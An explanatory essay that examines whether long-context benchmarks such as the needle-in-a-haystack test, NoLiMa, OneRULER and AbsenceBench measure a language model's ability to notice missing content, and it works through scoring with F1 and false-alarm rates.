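# Do language-model benchmarks test whether a model can notice what is missing?

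## How finding a needle differs from noticing a gap

The needle-in-a-haystack test is a popular benchmark of how well language models handle long documents. The tester hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack), then asks the model a question that the statement answers. Recent models rarely fail. *TimeStampEval* (2025), a paper on improving how language models search text, cites a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on haystacks the length of several long novels, and more than 99% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

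Many reading tasks, however, depend on noticing what is absent. A lawyer checks a contract for missing clauses, and a nurse notices that a discharge letter omits the patient's allergy. A model that finds what is present may not notice what is absent. Yet Chroma, a database company, describes the needle test as a simple retrieval task from which people often generalise to a model's handling of long texts as a whole. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked models to say which lines were missing from a document, and concluded from the poor results that popular evaluations do not cover this ability well.

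The standard needle test always contains a needle, so a high score is evidence only that a model can find text that is present. There is still a decent argument that a model with this ability should also be able to notice gaps when it has both the complete and cut versions of a document. It can search the cut version for each line of the complete one, as in a small needle test, and the lines it doesn't find are the missing ones. But this method also requires the model to recognize when a line is absent, which the standard test doesn't measure.

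### The needle test, step by step

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different models split the same text differently. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?*, report that a 20,480-word test prompt came to roughly 30,600 tokens for one model and 27,200 for another. A model's context is all the text available to it at once, including the instructions, documents and question.

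Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that keeps the whole context available while it writes. For each new token, the attention operation gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on what comes next. A deleted line has no tokens to weight, and Fu and colleagues suspect that this is why models have trouble noticing that it is missing.

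The needle test derives mainly from two earlier tests. The older one is passkey retrieval, which Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023) used in *Landmark Attention* as a quick check that a model they had modified to handle much longer contexts could retrieve information from far back in the text. Their prompt opens with a warning that important information is hidden in a lot of irrelevant text. It then repeats five short sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue." and so on) many times. At a random point, it gives a pass key, a random number between 1 and 50,000, and repeats it once. More filler follows, and the prompt breaks off where the model has to supply the number.

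A reply counts as correct if the first whole number in it matches the key. Mohtashami and Jaggi averaged results over 50 random keys at each prompt length. The unmodified model, Meta's LLaMA 7B, was designed for up to 2,048 tokens. It found the key in prompts up to slightly longer than that and failed completely on anything longer. The modified version still found the key in prompts of up to about 32,000 tokens.

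The developer Greg Kamradt made the test famous in November 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with a context of 128,000 tokens, or about 300 book pages. The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well* describes his set-up. The haystack was a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The needle was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. A second copy of GPT-4 graded the answers.

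Kamradt's code repository, *Needle In A Haystack*, reduces the procedure to three instructions: place the statement, ask for it, and repeat at other depths and lengths. Machlab and Battle (2024), in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, spell out the details of their own version:

1. Cut the filler text to the chosen length, ending on a full sentence.
2. Insert the needle between two sentences at the chosen depth, where 0% is the start of the text and 100% is the end.
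3. Put an instruction before the text, to answer only from the information provided, and a question after it.
4. Have another model grade the answer from 1 (nothing to do with the needle) to 5 (completely accurate).
5. Repeat for every combination of length and depth, and colour in a grid of the scores.

Most people picture the test as a grid, or heatmap. For eight of their nine models, Machlab and Battle filled a grid of 35 lengths by 35 depths, or 1,225 trials for a single needle. They calculate percentages by dividing the points won by the points available. Even the worst possible answer earns one point out of five, so a model that never found the needle would still score 20%.

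The early grids showed large areas of failure. Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show that GPT-4 Turbo started to fail in long contexts when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way through the text. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which had a 200,000-token context, fell progressively as the text grew. Some of these failures occurred even though the model could find the needle. Anthropic had trained Claude 2.1 not to answer from thin evidence, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* reports that adding one sentence pointing the model to the most relevant passage raised its accuracy on out-of-place needles from 27% to 98%.

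In both versions the tester helps the model a great deal. In the passkey prompt, the tester tells the model that there is something to find. Machlab and Battle worded their questions so that extracting the answer would be nearly trivial, and the phrase "the best thing to do in San Francisco" appears in both the question and the needle. A reader looking for a gap has no such phrase to search for.

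### Three tasks that all involve an absence

Suppose that someone copies a bread recipe out of a cookbook by hand and skips the line that calls for two teaspoons of salt.

A surface omission is a deletion that a line-by-line comparison with the original will find. If a cookbook lies open next to a handwritten copy of one of its bread recipes, a reader can find the lines missing from the copy without knowing anything about bread or even understanding the language. Any program that compares two files can do the same. AbsenceBench consists of such cases. In its poetry task, the model gets a complete poem and a student's recitation of it, and has to list the lines that the student left out.

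**The missing fact must be inferred.** Now suppose the reader has only the recipe card, without the cookbook, and must decide whether anything is missing. To notice that the salt is missing, the reader has to know that bread normally contains it. This is a semantic omission, which a reader can recognise only by working out what ought to be there. It is also less clear-cut, because every recipe leaves out countless ingredients and most of those absences are fine. Even the missing salt is arguable, since traditional Tuscan bread has none.

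Even when the source is available, comparing it with the text is not always enough to find what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models that check a doctor's note against a transcript of the consultation. The transcript contains every fact, but the note rewords what was said, and a good short note deliberately leaves some of it out, so the model still has to work out which facts belong in the note.

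Suppose a friend hands over a bread recipe that omits the salt and asks only for the quantities for four loaves instead of one. A helper who multiplies every number by four has done what the friend asked, but the bread will be bland. To do better, the helper must notice the missing salt while working on the quantities and then decide that it is worth mentioning. This makes the ability hard to measure, because a helper who says nothing may have missed the omission or may have noticed it and taken it for a matter of taste.

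Fu and colleagues call their benchmark "merely a necessary bar". They warn that a model which passes it may still fail to notice missing evidence or skipped steps of reasoning, and that side-by-side comparison may make models look better than they would in more natural situations. The warning seems right, but it is less clear that a model must be able to find gaps by comparison before it can notice other kinds. A baker would quickly spot a bread recipe without flour but might well overlook one line dropped from a poem of a thousand lines, because the first task takes knowledge of bread and the second takes patience. A model could also be good at either task and bad at the other, so each task needs its own evidence.

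"Omission" can mean leaving something out of one's own answer or failing to notice that something is missing from someone else's. A person who forgets the salt when dictating a recipe from memory might still see at once that it is missing from another person's recipe. So a study showing that models write incomplete summaries does not by itself show that they can't detect an incomplete one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures in separate experiments. It also explains why reviewers have a harder time with omissions than with commission errors, meaning content that someone wrongly added or altered. A reviewer can see the mistake in a recipe that calls for two cups of salt, but has to think of salt before noticing that a recipe has none.

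### How to score an answer about what is missing

The obvious measure is recall, the share of the correct items that the model reports. Machlab and Battle point out that recall has always meant this in research on search engines, but in needle tests it usually means whether the model repeated one planted fact. This looser sense does little harm when there is a single needle and a specific question, but it would be seriously misleading in a test of absence.

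Suppose a model sees a 100-line poem and a copy with ten lines removed, the same proportion that AbsenceBench removes from its documents, and has to list the missing lines. If it copies out the whole original, its list will include all ten, giving it perfect recall even though it has detected nothing. Fu and colleagues give this as their reason for not scoring by recall.

The copying shows up in precision, the share of the reported items that are correct. Only ten of the 100 copied lines are really missing, so precision is 0.1. The F1 score combines the two measures as their harmonic mean:

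$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An ordinary average would give the copying model a respectable 0.55. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers and can never be more than twice as large, so a precision of 0.1 caps the F1 score at 0.2 however good the recall is. Here is how some possible answers to the poem task come out:

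| The model's answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 lines of the original | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Seven missing lines and three that are not missing | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Three missing lines and nothing else | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.46 |

The copying model has the highest recall by a wide margin, while the most cautious answer has the highest precision. The second answer has the highest F1, and it is probably the one someone would prefer when getting help with a poem.

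The same calculation can be applied to omissions from a model's own answer. Chen and colleagues gave models a list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Asked about one word at a time, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models reached F1 scores from 0.60 for the smallest to 0.77 for the largest. The same models scored between 0.26 and 0.48 when asked to write out all the words that fit the rule. They had to answer without reasoning tokens (text that a model generates for itself before it answers). When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could reason first, the gap between its two scores shrank from 0.26 to 0.01, so the weakness on this task comes from answering without reasoning rather than from a general limit of language models.

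F1 also can't measure how well a reviewer handles intact documents. If a poem has no missing lines, calculating recall means dividing by zero. Testing a reviewer on intact documents is important because one that calls every recipe card incomplete will catch every incomplete card. The false-alarm rate is the share of complete documents that the reviewer wrongly flags as incomplete. A reviewer that flags 60 of 100 incomplete cards is less useful if it also flags 55 of 100 complete ones.

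Fox and colleagues insist on reporting the two rates side by side for this reason. They call detection usable only if its rate exceeds the same reviewer's false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain and the false-alarm rate is 10% or lower. Even 10% is a lenient limit when gaps are rare. Suppose 100 cards in a pile of 1,000 have a line missing, and a reviewer catches 60% of those with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It will flag 60 damaged cards and 90 intact ones, so three out of every five warnings will be wrong.

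## What a high needle-in-a-haystack score shows

People often take a high needle score to mean that a model has read the whole text and can use any part of it. When OpenAI reported near-perfect results for GPT-6 Astra on texts of up to a million tokens, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the company "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges".

That may be right about finding things, but people ask models to do more than that with long documents. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues object in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* that needle tests, book summaries and the gathering of scattered facts are all called "long-context" just because the input is long. Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues argue in *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* that successful recall doesn't show that a model can reason over a long text.

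The classic test is easy in at least five ways. The question specifies what to look for and shares words with the needle. The needle is unrelated to the surrounding text. There is always an answer to find. The grader mostly checks whether the model repeated the needle, with little penalty for anything else it adds. Researchers have changed all five features, though rarely one at a time, and scores usually fell.

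### Taking away the shared words

In Kamradt's test, the question repeats part of the needle, so a model can find it by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses needles and questions that share almost no words. Each needle names a character and gives one fact about them, and the model needs some general knowledge to connect the fact to the question. For example, a question might ask which character has been to Paris, when the text says only that one of them lives beside the Louvre. On a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap between question and text, the classic needle test scores 0.905 and *NoLiMa* scores 0.069.

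"NoLiMa: Long-Context Evaluation Beyond Literal Matching" tested 13 models with advertised contexts of at least 128,000 tokens. They did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half their short-text scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

GPT-4.1 has a perfect score on ordinary needles, but on NoLiMa it scored 97.0% on short texts, 79.8% at 32,000 tokens and 64.7% at 128,000. The short-text score shows that the model nearly always has the general knowledge it needs. In longer texts, it more often fails to find the right sentence when no word in the question points to it. Modarressi and colleagues attribute this to attention, which is harder in a long text when there are no literal matches.

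Reasoning before answering did not prevent large drops in scores on longer texts. On the ten hardest pairs of question and needle, OpenAI's o1's score fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens, and the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1% to 58.6%.

Small models still had this problem in late 2026. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. Over the same range, its score on a more ordinary question-answering task fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. The paper's remedy, a change to how the model handles word positions, raised the NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%.

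This weakness matters little for comparing a document with a copy that has lines removed, because every remaining line matches the original word for word. It matters more when the wording has changed. For example, a model that checks whether a doctor's note mentions the patient's allergy may have to recognise the allergy under another name. If it can't, it will wrongly report that the note omits the allergy.

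### Small needles in a relevant haystack

A sentence about sandwiches stands out in a collection of essays about start-up companies. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduced a test based on whole novels, lists the fact that unrelated needles are easier to retrieve among the needle test's weaknesses. *UNREAL* (2026) offers some direct evidence from the NoLiMa scores of a model that received the passage containing the answer along with other passages. Passages that a search system had picked as relevant lowered the score more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew as more passages were added.

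Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack* (later retitled *Hidden in the Haystack*), also varied the size of the needle. They took questions from three existing collections, on the genetics of brain diseases, general knowledge and mathematics. For each question they prepared three passages containing the answer. The shortest held little more than the answer, and each longer one added supporting material. They then placed the passage at various points among distractors, documents that resemble the relevant one but don't answer the question. The distractors totaled about 20,000 tokens, which is short by current standards.

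All seven models did better with longer passages. These are the results for three of them on the biomedical questions, averaged over all positions:

| Model | Shortest passage, with distractors | Longest passage, with distractors | Longest passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48% | 73% | 96% |

The shortest passage contained enough to answer the questions, since all three models scored 96% or more when they saw nothing else. Scores also depended heavily on where the passage appeared. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94% of the biomedical questions correctly when the shortest passage came first, but 33% when it came near the end. With the longest passage, its score fell from 84% to 65%.

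It is less clear that size itself is the cause. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they held the distractors fixed, so a longer passage also made up a larger share of the text. In the biomedical example they print, the longer passages also repeat key information. The question asks where a certain genetic variant lies, and the longest passage gives the position three times, while the shortest gives it once. The medium passage doesn't repeat the answer, but it adds a database query that repeats the variant's identifier, which gives the model another literal match with the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 48% to 62% with that addition. Some of the benefit of size may therefore come, again, from words shared with the question.

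Either way, the result counts against using a model to confirm that a short clause is missing from a contract. The model would have to rule out that the clause is there, and these models most often overlooked short passages among similar ones.

### Letting the answer be "none"

The standard test never asks about something that isn't in the text. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) adds such questions in OneRULER, a benchmark that extends an earlier English-only one to 26 languages. Native speakers translated the instructions. The haystack for each language is a book in that language, such as *Little Women* for English and *Don Quixote* for Spanish, cut to 8,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. Each combination of task, language and length has 50 examples.

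OneRULER has five retrieval tasks in which the needles are sentences of the form "The special magic number for 'field' is: 2140194." In each task, the model must report which magic numbers the text gives for a certain word, and the question includes the instruction "If no such numbers exist, please answer 'none'."

| Task | What the book contains | What the question asks for | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
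| Single | One word with a number | That word | Its number |
| Multi-key | Four words, each with a number | One of the four | Its number |
| Multi-value | One word with four numbers | That word | All four numbers |
| Multi-query | Several words, each with a number | Two of them | Both numbers |
| None | Four words, each with a number | A fifth word | "None" |

Kim and colleagues tested six models in all the languages: Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, and two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. They also tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the English part.

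The most striking result comes from the single-needle task, where the needle is always present. The models did this task with and without the sentence that allows "none" as an answer. At 128,000 tokens, including the sentence cut accuracy by 32%. The needle was in the book both times and the question was otherwise the same, so the models were failing to report a number they could often report when "none" wasn't offered as an answer.

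Many of the errors were false reports of absence, or false alarms in the terms used for reviewers, and o3-mini made them most often. On the None task, models made the opposite error, giving one of the four decoy numbers when they should have answered "none". So a bias against reporting that something is missing can't explain all the errors.

A score on the None task means little without the score on the multi-key task, which is identical except that the question asks about one of the four words in the book. A program that always answered "none" would get every item right on the None task and every item wrong on the multi-key task.

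Kim and colleagues suggest two explanations for the 32% drop, and both could be true. The extra sentence may make models overly cautious, which would resemble Claude 2.1's reluctance to answer from thin evidence. Developers may also have trained their models on needle tests without a "none" option, in which case some of the near-perfect scores reflect practice on the format.

The language of the instructions also affected scores. At 64,000 tokens, the models averaged 91% on English books with English instructions and 71% on English books with Korean instructions. The text was equally hard to read in both cases, so a needle score doesn't measure only how much of the text a model has "read".

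The comparisons between languages are harder to interpret because each language has only one book, so some of the differences in scores could come from the books. At the two longest lengths, Polish had the highest average on the retrieval tasks at 88%, English was sixth with 83.9%, and Chinese was fourth from the bottom with 62.1%. At 128,000 tokens, o3-mini scored 92% in Polish and 67% in English.

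In its visible reasoning for one attempt at the multi-value task, DeepSeek-R1 goes through *Little Women* chapter by chapter, lists one chapter after another as having no magic number, and gives a total of three. The task plants four, so the model either listed a chapter as having no number when it had one, or stopped before it reached the last number.

OneRULER only partly tests whether a model can notice what is missing, because the question names the missing thing. The model has to search for "field" and report that it found nothing. It doesn't have to notice, unprompted, that the book lacks something it should contain. But searching a text line by line for surface omissions also depends on being able to look for a specific item and report that it is absent.

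Even a low rate of false "none" answers would make such a search much less precise. Suppose that ten lines are missing from a copy of a 100-line poem, and that the model correctly identifies all ten but also wrongly answers "none" for one in ten of the 90 lines that are still there. It would report 19 lines as missing, nine of them wrongly, which gives a precision of 0.53 and an F1 score of 0.69. The same model would score 90% on a single-needle test with a "none" option.

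### No named target, and a check on the answer

OneRULER also has a task in which the question doesn't name a target. The model is given a long list of words and must list the ten most common. In the easy version, those ten appear 30 times each and the others 3 times each, and average accuracy in English was 36.4%. In the hard version, the ten appear 20 times each and the others 10 times each, and no model scored above 1%.

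These scores make the models look worse than they are, because an answer counts only if all ten words are right, and in the easy version models often got eight or nine. The task also requires counting, which is hard for language models for reasons unrelated to searching. A few lines of code would solve it. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models perform when the question doesn't name the target, though some of the failures are revealing. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B ignored the list and answered with words that are common in English generally, starting with "the", "and" and "of". o3-mini nearly always reached its 10,000-token limit before answering, and Kim and colleagues leave such cases out of their accuracy figures.

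A grader who checks only for the right answer can't tell whether the model got it from the text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to address this, with haystacks of 10,000 to a million characters. The model must give the answer and cite the needle that supports it. Some versions add a second needle that contradicts common knowledge, so that a model relying on what it already knows will answer incorrectly. This tests more strictly whether a model used the text. Requiring a citation wouldn't help test whether a model notices a missing line, however, because there is no passage to cite.

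### Scores in late 2026

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the best current models are far better at finding things. OpenAI now uses a harder needle test called MRCR. The haystack is a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as asking for a poem about the same animal. The model has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the third. The needles resemble one another and fit in with the rest of the conversation.

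In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reports these scores for the version with eight needles:

| Length in tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's context window as one million tokens, so the longer tests nearly fill it. The same source gives no MRCR scores for Anthropic's or Google's models.

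Anthropic has used a different test, GraphWalks, which fills the context with a list of links between points in a network. In one version, the model must name every point that links directly to a given one. In another, called BFS, it must follow the links outwards from a starting point and name the points a certain number of steps away. The test uses F1 scores, so naming wrong points lowers the score. According to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's June system card (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the first version at a million tokens. On BFS it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Mythos 5 could evidently find the relevant entries in a very long list, but it had more trouble when it had to use those entries to find others.

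Given results like these, the drops in NoLiMa and OneRULER probably overstate how badly the best current models would do on them. OpenAI's score at the longest MRCR length rose by more than 20 points from one model to the next. But MRCR questions always specify which reply to find, and that reply is always in the text. Astra's 96.3% therefore doesn't show how often it would answer "none" when a reply exists, or invent one when it doesn't.

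### What the test is good for

The needle test is most useful when a model fails it. Developers advertise the length of text that a model accepts, but the model may not be able to use all of that text. If a model can't repeat a plain sentence from the middle of a contract when the question practically quotes it, nobody should trust the model to summarise the contract. The test is cheap to run, works at any length, and lets the tester choose exactly where the needle goes, so it can reveal that a model misses text at a particular depth, as Kamradt found with GPT-4 Turbo. *One Thousand and One Pairs* criticises the test but credits it with giving testers this control over the needle's position.

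A failure should still be checked, since Claude 2.1 and o3-mini both lost points by declining to give answers that were in the text. And once every new model passes, the test no longer helps anyone choose between them. Kim and colleagues say all-green grids of perfect scores are common in papers that announce new models. They still think synthetic tests of this kind can remain useful, because testers can make them harder as models improve. MRCR is a good example of a harder test.

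A high score shows that a model can find a statement at any tested depth and context length and repeat it accurately, if the question points to it. The leading models couldn't do this in 2023. A high score also helps to explain failures on other tests. If a model with Astra's scores overlooked a line missing from a ten-page contract, the contract's length would be an unlikely cause, and so would an inability to find the remaining lines.

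## AbsenceBench: the same documents with lines removed

The needle test adds a sentence to a text and asks a model about it. In AbsenceBench, Fu and colleagues do roughly the reverse: they delete about a tenth of a document, show a model the complete and cut versions, and ask which lines are missing. The model can answer by comparing the two versions, and the documents are short by the standards of needle tests. The paper came out in June 2025, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, published it later that year as *Absence Bench* (2025).

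### The documents

Formally, a document is a list of $n$ elements, $D_{\text{orig}} = \{e_1, \dots, e_n\}$, where each element is a line of text or a number. A program removes a share $p$ of them, the set $D_{\text{omit}}$, which leaves

$$D_{\text{modified}} = D_{\text{orig}} \setminus D_{\text{omit}}$$

The model sees the original document, $D_{\text{orig}}$, and the version with lines removed, $D_{\text{modified}}$, and has to write out the missing lines, $D_{\text{omit}}$, exactly. Throughout the benchmark, $p$ is 0.1. The code released by Fu and colleagues treats $p$ as the probability of removing a line, so the share of missing lines can vary between documents.

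There are three types of document. These examples are shortened from the paper:

| Type | Original | Copy | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | A passage that includes "To me, I give these weedy rhymes" | The passage without that line | That line |
| Numbers | 117, 121, 125, 129, 133 | 117, 125, 129, 133 | 121 |
| Pull requests | Code that replaces the characters [, < and > | The same code without the line for < | The line for < |

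The poems come from a collection of verse in Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books. Fu and colleagues shortened them to lengths spread evenly between 100 and 1,000 lines. The average poem therefore has about 550 lines, and a perfect answer lists the about 55 lines that were removed.

The number sequences are artificial. Each starts between 0 and 9,999, uses steps of 1, 4, 7 or 13, and runs in ascending, descending or random order. When the numbers are in order, a reader can often find what is missing without the original. In a sequence that goes up by four, for example, a jump from 117 to 125 shows that 121 is missing. The published scores combine all three orders, so they don't show how much this helped.

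A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code. Its diff lists the lines the change would add or delete, along with a few unchanged lines for context. Fu and colleagues took diffs with 10 to 200 changed lines from the 20 GitHub projects with the most pull requests. They removed only changed lines that occur once in the diff, so that no removed line would still appear elsewhere in it. In the prompt, a developer has edited the project's history and wants to know whether any changes were lost. This is the most practical of the three tasks, since programmers do have to check for lost changes.

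Fu and colleagues report that the benchmark has 4,302 items, but their released data contain 3,278 (1,191 poems, 1,200 number sequences and 887 pull requests). Documents average 4,700 tokens in poetry, 1,500 in the number sequences and 1,700 in the pull requests. The smaller count is probably the right one for the published scores, because weighting these averages by the released counts gives 2,700 tokens, which matches the overall average in the paper. The average context is about 5,000 tokens, because the model sees nearly everything twice.

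### How the scoring works

A reported line counts as a hit only if it exactly matches a missing line. Fu and colleagues then calculate a "micro" F1 score, adding up the hits and errors from all documents of one type before computing precision and recall.

Pooling gives more weight to documents with more missing lines. A poem of 1,000 lines has about 100 missing lines and counts roughly ten times as much as a poem of 100 lines. Models did worse on longer poems, so the poetry scores are probably lower than they would be if every poem counted equally.

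### Scores of early-2025 models

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, two of them both with and without reasoning. These are ten of the 16 results, as F1 scores out of 100:

| Model | Average | Poetry | Numbers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
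| o3-mini, reasoning | 60.7 | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 30.4 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

Needle scores didn't predict how well GPT-4.1 and Mixtral 8x7B would compare two texts. GPT-4.1 can find a needle in a haystack the length of several novels, but it scored 54.3 on poems of a few hundred lines. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, has a perfect needle score at the length of these documents, but it came last here with 14.7.

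The average doesn't show how much scores varied by task, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on two of the three tasks, and its average would be 91 without the pull requests. No model scored above 40.0 on the pull requests, and the scores there hardly separate the models. On that task, GPT-4o came within a point of the best result, although its poetry score was less than half of Gemini's, and Gemini did slightly worse than GPT-4.1-mini. Since strong and weak models all got similar low scores, something other than their ability to spot a gap may be holding them down.

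One possible explanation for the low scores is over-reporting, where a model lists lines that aren't missing. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on a file format for describing benchmarks, includes two reruns of AbsenceBench in which the model found at least 92% of the lines missing from pull requests, but no more than 29% of the lines it listed were really missing. The pull requests have fewer than four missing lines each on average, so a few wrongly listed lines lower the score sharply. F1 scores alone can't show whether the early-2025 models made the same mistake, but if they did, their scores of 30 or 40 reflect trouble ruling out lines that were still there more than a failure to notice missing ones.

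The models were also not the strongest available. In JnBrymn's Hacker News thread about the paper, one commenter complained that it left out OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus models. The leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, doesn't show how newer models perform, because its four best scores come from the paper. Later models have done far better on the poems and numbers.

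### Length and the wording of the prompt

To see what makes the task hard, Fu and colleagues built a second set of documents in which the share of missing lines varied randomly from 0 to 50%. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without reasoning), GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick on this set.

Models scored lower on longer poems. Averaged over the three models, a linear fit to context length explains 55% of the variation in scores between poems, compared with 19% for number sequences and 8% for pull requests. Part of the difference may be because the number sequences and pull requests are shorter, which leaves less room for length to affect scores. The effect in poetry appears at under 5,000 tokens, whereas Fu and colleagues point out that length starts to lower scores in needle tests only beyond about 100,000.

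They also tried a second prompt, which they describe as putting the instructions after the documents. Scores fell for poems and numbers but hardly changed for pull requests:

| Model | Poetry, default | Poetry, second prompt | Numbers, default | Numbers, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.8 | 66.1 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.4 | 39.2 | 54.2 | 42.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.7 | 36.6 | 71.5 | 63.6 |

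The prompts in Fu and colleagues' appendix don't quite support their conclusion that models find omissions more easily when the instructions come first. Both prompts open with a description of the task and end with the question, but they label the texts differently. The default prompt introduces each text with a short phrase, which marks where the original and the recitation start. The second prompt gives one text directly after the other and explains which was which only afterwards. A person reading a 550-line poem followed directly by most of the same poem might also lose track of where one ended, and the second prompt's lower scores could easily come from that difficulty.

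Changing a few words in the prompt lowered Claude's poetry score by 12.7 points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models in the main results. Some of the ranking may therefore depend on how well the one prompt used happened to suit each model.

### Are fewer deletions really harder to find?

Surprisingly, models scored better when more of the document was missing, especially with poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest that a high deletion rate produces long runs of missing lines, which a model can copy out without interruption, whereas with only a few scattered deletions it has to keep stopping and starting.

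That may be true, but the F1 score would show the same pattern even if the model were equally good at every deletion rate. Suppose a model finds 90% of the missing lines in a 100-line poem and wrongly lists 5% of the lines that are still there. On average it would do this:

| Lines missing | Found | Wrongly listed | F1 | F1 from copying the whole poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
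| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

The model's accuracy on any single line is the same in all three rows. Its F1 score falls by more than half because false reports nearly double while correct ones drop from 45 to about two. The score for doing no work at all (last column) also rises steeply with the number of missing lines.

The finding is hard to interpret without separate figures for how many missing lines a model found and how many intact lines it wrongly listed as missing. If the share of missing lines that a model finds also drops when fewer are removed, scattered deletions are harder to find. A more direct test of Fu and colleagues' explanation would remove the same number of lines each time, sometimes as one block and sometimes scattered through the poem.

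Whatever their cause, the low scores at low deletion rates are a problem in practice. Someone checking a contract usually worries about one or two missing clauses, and if a model lists seven suspected omissions of which two are real, that person has a fair amount of rereading to do. The difficulty may not be unique to language models. Another commenter in the discussion started by JnBrymn thought the result unsurprising, since people also find one missing line harder to notice than ten.

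### The insertion control

A needle test usually inserts one needle, while AbsenceBench removes about 55 lines from an average poem and requires the model to report all of them. To check whether the number of lines caused the low scores, Fu and colleagues tested insertions instead of removals. They added lines about Harry Potter characters to the poems and pull requests at the same rate of 0.1 and asked three models to list the additions.

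| Model | Documents | F1, missing lines | F1, inserted lines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Poems | 73.5 | 99.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Poems | 30.2 | 99.5 | 69.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Poems | 32.8 | 99.5 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pull requests | 35.7 | 97.1 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Pull requests | 31.3 | 92.1 | 60.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Pull requests | 29.0 | 86.2 | 57.2 |

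Fu and colleagues report an average drop of 56.9%, but that figure is the average of six differences in percentage points. The mean score fell from 95.6 to 38.8, a relative drop of 59.5%. The distinction makes little difference to the argument, but it matters when comparing figures within the paper, because some of them are relative. For instance, the paper's reported 7.9% gain from reasoning is only about five points.

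The models listed dozens of lines accurately in the control, so the length of the answer does not explain why they did worse on omissions. Fu and colleagues go further and attribute the gap to the difference between omissions and insertions.

### Missing lines and extra lines are the same problem

One problem with this reading is that when a model has both versions of a document, a line missing from one is an extra line in the other. A program that finds missing lines prints each line of text A that text B lacks. Swapping A and B makes the same program find extra lines, so neither task is logically harder.

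In a transformer, each token has a key, which the model compares with a query to set how much attention the token gets. Fu and colleagues argue that a deleted line has no key in the cut version. In the Hacker News discussion that JnBrymn started, a commenter, yorwba, pointed out that the line does have keys in the original, which the model is also given. In both tasks, one text has a passage that the other lacks, and attention can reach that passage.

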